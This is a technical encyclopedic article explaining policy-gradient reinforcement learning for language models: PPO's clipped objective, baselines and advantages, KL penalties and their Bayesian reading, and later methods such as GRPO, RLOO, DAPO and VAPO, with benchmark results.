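# PPO, DAPO and VAPO: policy-gradient reinforcement learning for aligning language models

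## How reinforcement learning is applied to a language model

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), DAPO and VAPO are algorithms for reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Here the system is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). OpenAI designed PPO in 2017 for simulated robots and video games, and from 2019 used it to align language models, which means bringing their behaviour closer to what people want. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) and VAPO (Value-model-based Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization) followed in 2025, for models that generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

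The three algorithms share one basic calculation, the policy gradient. They differ mainly in how they estimate whether a response was better than expected and in how much one update can change the model.

### From pretraining to a reward

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but that is a different task from following an instruction. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model better at following instructions by training it to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows SFT. It requires a way to score the responses that the model writes itself, but no example responses to imitate.

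InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, established the procedure that later work followed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. Finally, they used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to score higher on another 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human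 values in general.

A reward model learns from comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four continuations of a text, asked for the best one, and trained a network to give that one the highest score. For two responses with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, this method puts the probability that a person prefers the first at $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. A response scoring 3 should therefore beat one scoring 2 about 73% of the time, and so should a response scoring 103 against one scoring 102, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

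When answers can be checked, the reward model can be replaced by a verifier, a rule or program that marks a response right or wrong. *DAPO* (2025) uses the simplest kind for mathematics, which gives +1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 if it does not. Because a rule can misread a fraction or a square root, *DAPO* also uses a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer is an integer.

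Developers often depart from this order of stages. Lambert traces the changes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then a small round of reinforcement learning against verifiers on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek alternated SFT and reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1: SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, long reinforcement learning on checkable problems, SFT again on about 800,000 samples, and a last round of reinforcement learning that mixed verifiers with reward models. By 2026, several laboratories were training separate specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then merging their skills into one model. The DAPO and VAPO experiments skipped SFT and started from a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B.

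### Writing as a sequence of decisions

When reinforcement learning is applied to a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model itself, which has parameters $\theta$ and gives each possible action a probability. The next state is the current text with the chosen token added, so the transition involves no randomness. The episode ends when the model emits an end-of-text token. A rollout is one complete response sampled in this way for training.

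The reward normally arrives only at the last token, and every earlier token gets zero, so the signal is very sparse. *DAPO* allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens and gave each response a single score. Many systems also subtract a small penalty at each token for drifting from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. Classical reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually does not, because the score applies to the whole response.

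### The policy gradient and the baseline

Training aims to raise the average reward. For a prompt $x$ and possible responses $y$ with reward $R(y)$, that average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y).$$

The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which to change the parameters so that $J$ rises fastest. No one can sum over all possible responses, but a small identity, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy actually writes:

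$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(y) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

REINFORCE, the oldest of the policy-gradient algorithms used here, samples rollouts, computes the parameter change that would make each token more likely, multiplies each change by the reward, and averages the results. This gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

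A toy case makes the noise visible. Suppose the policy has one parameter $\theta$ and only two possible responses. It writes A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, currently 0.6, and B with probability 0.4. A reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2. Raising $\theta$ makes A likelier, and calculus gives $\nabla \log \pi = 0.4$ for A and $-0.6$ for B. Now subtract from each reward a fixed number, the baseline, here the average reward of 2.6:

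| | Estimate if A is drawn | Estimate if B is drawn | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2 | 0.24 | 1.18 |
| Baseline of 2.6 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Without the baseline, a draw of B lowers $\theta$ and so makes B more likely, even though B is the worse response, because REINFORCE reinforces any response with a positive score. A's larger push outweighs B's only over many draws. With the baseline, either draw moves $\theta$ in the right direction. The average is the same in both rows, but the standard deviation is twelve times smaller with the baseline, so plain REINFORCE would need 144 times as many rollouts for equal precision. Real gains are often more modest. If a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy is right a quarter of the time, subtracting the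 baseline cuts the number of rollouts by a factor of 2.25.

The average never moves because probabilities always sum to one. For any baseline $b(s)$ that does not depend on the action under judgement,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[ b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \big] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

If the baseline is the average reward of several responses to one prompt, it depends partly on the reward of the response being evaluated. The leave-one-out variant of REINFORCE avoids this by comparing each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Lambert shows that including the response's own reward in the average only shrinks the difference by a constant factor.

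The gradient estimate also tends to get noisier as rollouts get longer. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the variance of plain REINFORCE when the final reward is between 0 and 1. This limit rises in proportion to the number of actions. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the variance, but long rollouts take a lot of compute to generate.

### Value and advantage

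The natural baseline is the reward to expect from the present state. Reinforcement learning calls this the value of the state, $V(s)$: the average final reward if the policy carries on writing from $s$. A companion quantity, $Q(s,a)$, is the average final reward if the policy first takes action $a$ and then carries on. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which measures how much better an action turns out than the policy's average at that point. Because a token leads to exactly one next state and pays nothing until the end, the advantage of any token but the last is simply the change in value that it brings, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$.

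Suppose a policy solves a problem 25% of the time, so the prompt has a value of 0.25. The policy writes a useful first step that raises its chance of success to 60%, giving that step an advantage of +0.35. It then makes an arithmetic error that lowers the value to 0.05, an advantage of −0.55. The final answer is wrong and the reward is 0, so the last step has an advantage of −0.05. The three advantages add up to −0.25, which is the reward received minus the reward expected at the start. An algorithm that used all these values could reinforce the good step and discourage the error, whereas one that used only the final reward and the prompt's value would assign −0.25 to every token, including those in the good step.

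True values are unknown, and the algorithms handle this differently. PPO trains a second network, the value model or critic, to predict the final reward at every token, then combines those predictions with the actual reward using a formula called generalised advantage estimation. The value model's task is harder than the reward model's. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reward model stays fixed during training, while the value model must keep up with a policy that changes after every batch. DAPO has no value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as a baseline, called a group baseline, so all tokens of a response share one advantage.

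### Entropy and KL divergence

Two measures describe what training does to a policy's probabilities. Entropy is the spread of its choices at a given point:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. In the toy case, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67 (with natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options. If training pushes them to 0.95 and 0.05, entropy drops to 0.20. A policy with very low entropy produces nearly the same response each time, so it stops discovering better ones.

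Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only if they agree everywhere. If a policy's two probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.95 and 0.05, the divergence is 0.33 measured from the new policy and 0.56 measured from the old one. Because of this asymmetry, KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one. Lambert accepts a viewer's correction on this point in *Q&A 2*, a set of course slides.

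### AIME avg@32

*DAPO* and *VAPO* compare algorithms on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students. Each three-hour exam has 15 questions with integer answers from 0 to 999, and two exams a year give a set of 30 problems. A model's answers vary between attempts, so *DAPO* runs the set 32 times and reports the average accuracy, written avg@32. A score of 50 could mean that the model always solves the same half of the problems, or that it solves each problem half the time.

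*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports AIME 2024 scores of 5 points for ordinary PPO, 47 for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning run, 50 for DAPO and 60 for VAPO. All four runs started from Qwen2.5-32B, which makes the scores useful for comparing algorithms. They are less precise than one might expect from 960 attempts, because repeating the problems averages out the luck of sampling but not the choice of problems. Ten points correspond to three of the thirty problems.

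The scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard from the evaluation firm Vals AI, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 98.13% in April 2026. The firm no longer runs the test on new models because the best ones already score close to the maximum.

### From PPO to the return of value models

The policy-gradient method REINFORCE dates from 1992. With such methods, taking several update steps on the same batch of data often changed the policy destructively. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem by clipping the objective, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far in one round. Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to GPT-2 in 2019, with a reward model and a KL penalty. Work on summarisation followed in 2020, and InstructGPT in 2022.

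DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024. GRPO kept PPO's clipping but replaced the value model with a group baseline. After DeepSeek-R1 showed strong reasoning with GRPO in early 2025, open-source developers largely abandoned value models. Wei and colleagues report that these developers cited memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates.

ByteDance's Seed team then published three papers in six weeks. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 4 March 2025) traced PPO's failure on long reasoning to the value model and introduced a repaired version, VC-PPO, which raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0. DAPO, written with Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, followed on 17 March and improved GRPO rather than PPO. VAPO, dated 14 April, combined techniques from VC-PPO and DAPO.

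Interest in value models revived in 2026. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) appeared in April, and in August *Le Critique* (2026) gave the value model information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution. Also in August, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) matched or beat a group baseline while sampling one response per prompt. In September, *EasyPPO* (2026) addressed two causes of unstable value models. In November, Wei and colleagues reported more than 1,200 training runs comparing PPO with GRPO. PPO generally led when each update used few rollouts, but GRPO often caught up or overtook it when each update used many.

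## The PPO update, step by step

PPO trains a language model in a loop. The policy writes a batch of responses, a reward model scores them, gradient steps update the policy, and the updated policy writes the next batch. Because generating text is slow, PPO takes several gradient steps per batch, whereas plain REINFORCE takes one. PPO's clipped objective discourages overly large changes to the policy during the extra steps.

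*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes an open reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarisation. The team trained models from Pythia, an open family of language models, to summarise Reddit posts, using versions with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each run used a million rollouts in batches of 512, so it repeated the loop about 1,950 times.

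### One iteration

1. The policy writes a summary for each of 512 posts. The software stores the probability that the policy gave to every token it chose. The policy as it stands at this moment is the sampling policy.
2. The reward model reads each post with its summary and scores it. The reference policy computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, from which the software works out the penalty for drift.
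3. The value model makes its prediction at every token, and generalised advantage estimation gives each token its advantage.
4. The optimiser takes four gradient steps on the batch. Each step raises PPO's objective for the policy and also reduces the value model's squared prediction error.
5. The updated policy becomes the new sampling policy, and the software discards the old rollouts.

The advantages stay fixed during the gradient steps, while the policy's probabilities change. Huang and colleagues used the whole batch for each of their four steps, but other developers split it into minibatches and take a step on each. Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common. After the first step, the policy in training differs slightly from the one that generated the text, and the remaining parts of PPO deal with that mismatch.

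### The four networks and their cost

PPO with a reward model needs four networks, each usually a language model in its own right. A rough rule for training with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision is 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A frozen network needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. If all four networks have 6.9 billion parameters, the rule gives these figures:

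| Network | Job | Work per batch | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Generates token by token, then learns at every gradient step | 110 GB |
| Value model | Predicts the reward to come at each token | Reads every response once, then learns at every gradient step | 110 GB |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | Reads every response once | 14 GB |
| Reference policy | Supplies probabilities for the drift penalty | Reads every response once | 14 GB |

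The total is about 250 GB, plus memory for intermediate results, compared with 110 GB for supervised fine-tuning of the same policy. The value model accounts for 44% of the 250 GB. Even with eight H100 GPUs per machine, Huang and colleagues moved the reward model and the reference policy to CPU memory for their largest runs. Replacing the reward model with a verifier saves little memory compared with removing the value model.

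### The clipped objective

PPO compares the current policy with the sampling policy through the probability ratio of each token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\text{probability of the token under the current policy}}{\text{probability of the token under the sampling policy}}.$$

Suppose the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 0.50, and one gradient step raises it to 0.55. The ratio is now 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, so the token has 1.1 times its original weight in the objective. Before the first step on a batch, every ratio is 1. Since $\nabla\rho = \rho\,\nabla\log\pi$, the first step is an ordinary policy-gradient step.

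The simplest objective for the later steps is the average of $\rho_t A_t$, the ratio times the advantage. Its weakness is that a token with a positive advantage goes on adding to the objective for as long as its ratio rises, although the advantage describes how the token performed under the old policy. Schulman and colleagues therefore maximise

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big].$$

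The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the usual setting, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. PPO then takes the lower of the unclipped and clipped terms, so the result never exceeds the unclipped term.

What happens to a token depends on the sign of its advantage and on whether its ratio lies inside the range. A ratio can leave the range on either side, so the four cases fill six rows. Here the advantage is +1 or −1:

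| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 (inside) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the token's probability |
| +1 | 1.5 (above) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 (below) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.9 (inside) | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Lowers the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.5 (below) | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
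| −1 | 1.5 (above) | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the token's probability |

The gradient is zero only when the ratio has already left the range in the direction the advantage favours. For example, PPO does not further reinforce a good token that has become 50% more likely, or further penalise a bad token that has become half as likely.

Taking the minimum matters when a token's ratio has moved the wrong way. All tokens share the same parameters, so a step that improves one token can halve the probability of another, even one with a positive advantage. At a ratio of 0.5 the clipped term is flat, so on its own it would provide no gradient to correct the mistake. The unclipped term is smaller there, so the minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a slope, and the next step can push the probability back up.

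Because parameters are shared, clipping also does not stop a ratio from changing. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, points out that a flat objective removes the incentive to move the ratio further but does not prevent it from moving.

### Dual clipping

Clipping limits how much a token with a positive advantage can affect the update. Its gradient is $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi$ until the ratio $\rho$ passes 1.2 and zero after that, so the coefficient on $\nabla\log\pi$ never exceeds 1.2 times its starting value. A token with a negative advantage has no such limit. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio reaches 50, the unclipped term is −50 and the clipped term is −1.2. PPO takes the minimum, −50, so the coefficient is 50 times as large as it was at a ratio of 1, and an error in this token's advantage estimate can dominate the update.

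A ratio of 50 sounds extreme, but a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.05 is enough. Such jumps are unlikely after one or two small steps on fresh rollouts. They become more likely in large distributed systems, where some rollouts come from a policy that is many updates old. The developers of the game-playing system in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) faced this problem and added a second limit for negative advantages:

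$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_t\big),\; c\,A_t\Big), \qquad c > 1.$$

With $c = 3$ and an advantage of −1, the objective at a ratio of 2 is −2, and the gradient still lowers the token's probability. At a ratio of 50, the objective is held at −3 and the gradient is zero. The weight on the gradient of a token with a negative advantage is therefore at most three times its value at the start, when the ratio is 1.

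Dual clipping limits a token's influence on the update but doesn't limit the ratio. Another drawback is that the batch no longer lowers the probability of a bad token that has become 50 times more likely. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) kept the technique when the developers extended their system to a larger pool of game characters.

### Why PPO replaced TRPO

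PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), maximises the average of $\rho_t A_t$ under an explicit constraint that the average KL divergence between the old and new policies stays below a fixed number. TRPO approximates the objective as linear and the constraint as quadratic, then solves the resulting problem with the conjugate gradient algorithm. This requires second-order information (how the slope itself changes) and many extra passes through the network for each update. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, call this amount of computation prohibitive at scale.

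Schulman and colleagues wanted to match TRPO's reliability using ordinary gradient steps. Their clipping method takes a few lines of code. Unlike TRPO, it also works when the policy and the value model share parameters, or when the network contains random noise.

A KL penalty in the objective also needs only ordinary gradients, so Schulman and colleagues compared it with clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, ahead of 0.76 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.70 for $\epsilon = 0.3$. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because the score on one task was far below the random policy's. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest in 30, but ACER, an older and more complicated method, had the better final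 score in 28.

The policies in the robotics tests were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, trained from random parameters. Language-model developers took $\epsilon = 0.2$ from this search. Researchers later disagreed about whether large pretrained models face the danger that clipping guards against.

### The experiments that made PPO the standard for alignment

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The first two tasks were to continue a book excerpt in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. A reward model trained on only 5,000 human comparisons was enough for labellers to prefer the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness.

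Summarisation went less well, because the model mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit and 98% on news. With 60,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they slightly preferred a trivial method that copied the first three sentences to the model. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers had checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. PPO had raised the reward, but the reward did not measure what the researchers meant by a good summary.

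In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) responded mainly by improving the data. They trained labellers closely, answered their questions in a chat room and collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The policies had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and each used reward and value models of its own size. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

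The larger PPO model did better still. Its summaries were longer than the human ones, which may have helped, but after a correction for length people still preferred the model's summaries about 65% of the time. Training it took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect as many human demonstrations for the supervised models, so their comparison does not separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from that of extra human effort.

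InstructGPT extended the method from one task to following instructions in general, with policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version's outputs to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions.

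PPO training also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues countered this by adding a pretraining loss, so that each update also raised the probability of ordinary text from the pretraining data:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

The first part is the reward model's score $r$ minus a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The drift $d$ is the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the SFT model. The second part is the negative of the pretraining loss, averaged over pretraining texts $z$. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of the penalty and the pretraining loss. Adding the pretraining term recovered much of the lost performance. This variant is called PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT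 refers to it.

### Implementation choices for language models

Other developers struggled to repeat these results, partly because they depended heavily on details that the published formulas leave out. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 such details, several of which concern the assumptions behind the ratio and the reward.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same policy gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. This makes the ratio differ from 1 before any learning has happened, and it makes the drift penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off in all stages of training.

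The reward model's score is meaningful only for a finished response, because its training uses only the score at the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues gave every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1, which also encouraged the policy to finish in time. The policy must first learn from SFT how to end a response. It can't if developers also use the end-of-text token to pad short examples to equal length, as many do, because the software then ignores that token during training.

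Huang and colleagues initialized the value model from a copy of the reward model, which can already score summaries, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. Stiennon and colleagues also gave the value model its own parameters, because in a network shared with the policy, early updates from value training partly destroyed what the policy had learned in pretraining.

They also rescaled the advantages in each batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This step, called whitening, keeps the size of updates steady, but it can change an advantage's sign. For example, raw advantages of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The token with a raw advantage of 0.2 led to a better result than the value model predicted, but the update now pushes its probability down because its advantage is below the batch average.

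Most of these choices are based on reasoning and precedent, not controlled tests. Huang and colleagues did test one optional step, rescaling the rewards as well as the advantages. This produced shorter summaries that won less often, but the difference in win rate largely disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length. In their best run, the 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-3.5. Two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model failed badly, winning less than 20% of the time even though their rewards rose.

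### The case for something simpler

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that preference training does not have the problem PPO solves, which is that large, noisy updates can ruin a policy. Such updates can be disastrous when a policy starts from random parameters, as in Schulman's robotics tests. A fine-tuned language model starts with most of its probability on a few tokens. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, Ahmadian and colleagues found that after the first token of a response, the most likely next token held about 60% of the probability and the top 16 held more than 90%. They therefore expected gradients to be less noisy in this setting and destructive updates to be rare.

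Their measurements of clipping fit this argument. On average, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in each batch. When they turned clipping off for both the policy and the value model, learning did not suffer and the reward rose slightly.

They proposed to drop the value model too and treat a whole response as a single action. Their preferred method is the leave-one-out variant of REINFORCE (RLOO). If $k$ responses to a prompt earn rewards that add up to $S$, the response with reward $R_i$ has the advantage

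$$A_i = R_i - \frac{S - R_i}{k-1}.$$

RLOO multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by this advantage and averages the results over the $k$ responses.

With rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the best response has a baseline of 5/3 and an advantage of +1.33. The two middle responses have an advantage of 0, and the worst has −1.33. RLOO doesn't need a value model or a probability ratio.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the methods on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the dataset's reference summaries or preferred replies. The table gives the percentage of wins:

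| Method | Summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a value model, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO has the advantage of several responses per prompt, so REINFORCE with a running average is the fairer comparison with PPO. REINFORCE still beat PPO in every case, by 3 points on summaries and by 23 on dialogue with Llama.

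The size of that last gap is a reason for caution. On dialogue, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies averaging 16.5 tokens, while the other methods in the table averaged between 39 and 61. Such short replies suggest a poorly tuned run as much as a weakness of the algorithm. Huang and colleagues' result also suggests poor tuning, because their PPO model, a Pythia model of the same size, won nearly 80% of its comparisons on the same summarisation dataset, against 67.6% here. The figures are only roughly comparable, since the judges differed and the higher figure comes from the best of several runs. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's judgements against human ones.

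The low rate of clipping also depends on the set-up. Ahmadian and colleagues took two gradient steps per batch. Every ratio is 1 at the first step, so clipping can only take effect at the second. With more steps per batch, the policy could move further from the one that generated the responses, and clipping would occur more often. Their experiments show that clipping is unnecessary when updates are few and small, but they don't show that PPO is the wrong method for aligning language models.

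Training conditions have since moved closer to those PPO was designed for. Yao and colleagues describe current language-model training as typically off-policy, meaning that the policy being trained differs from the one that produced the data. Developers often split a large batch of rollouts into many minibatches. They also generate text with specialised software that computes slightly different numerical results from the training software, so the probability ratio can differ from 1 even at the first step. Yao and colleagues consider limiting the update essential for stable training under these conditions, but argue that the probability ratio is a poor quantity to limit.

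## The reference policy and the KL penalty

Clipping compares the policy only with the one that generated the current batch, so changes can accumulate across batches. Suppose each batch raises a token's probability by 20%, the point at which clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ removes the incentive to go further. A probability of 0.01 then grows to 0.95 in 25 batches, although no ratio leaves the permitted range. PPO for language models therefore usually adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Because the reference stays frozen, this penalty limits total drift from the SFT model.

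Lambert calls the combination of clipping and a KL penalty double regularisation, and points out that the clipping often has no effect. With a single gradient step per batch, clipping never takes effect, so only the KL penalty restrains the policy. DAPO takes 16 gradient steps per batch and has no KL penalty, so it relies on clipping. Some newer methods penalise divergence from the sampling policy instead of the reference policy. Yao and colleagues propose one such method, in which the penalty replaces clipping and does not limit total drift.

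### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt with possible responses $y$ and rewards $R(y)$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the price of drift: each unit of divergence costs $\beta$ units of reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average reward. Even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, the best policy would write the same response every time.

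With the penalty, the best policy has a simple formula. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator does not sum to one, but dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$, turns it into a probability distribution:

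$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$: the reference probabilities, each multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one.

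Take a problem to which the reference policy gives three answers. A wrong answer has a probability of 0.7 and a reward of 0. Two right answers, A and B, have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and a reward of 1 each. At $\beta = 0.5$, each right answer's probability is multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, which gives weights of 0.70, 1.48 and 0.74. Dividing by their total of 2.92 gives the third row below:

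| | Wrong answer | Right answer A | Right answer B | Average reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty on drift from the reference policy, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the wrong answer's probability is close to zero. The right answers keep their 2:1 ratio at every $\beta$, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. A right answer that is rare under the reference policy therefore stays just as rare relative to a common one.

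### The Bayesian reading

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference policy as the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of a right answer are 3 to 7. At $\beta = 0.5$, the evidence multiplies these odds by 7.39, giving about 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.76. When $\beta$ is large, the evidence is weak and the policy stays close to the reference.

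This view usefully separates two kinds of failure. If the reward model favours the wrong responses, $\pi^*$ itself is a bad target. If $\pi^*$ is a good target but training stops short of it, or the network cannot represent it, the problem lies in the optimisation.

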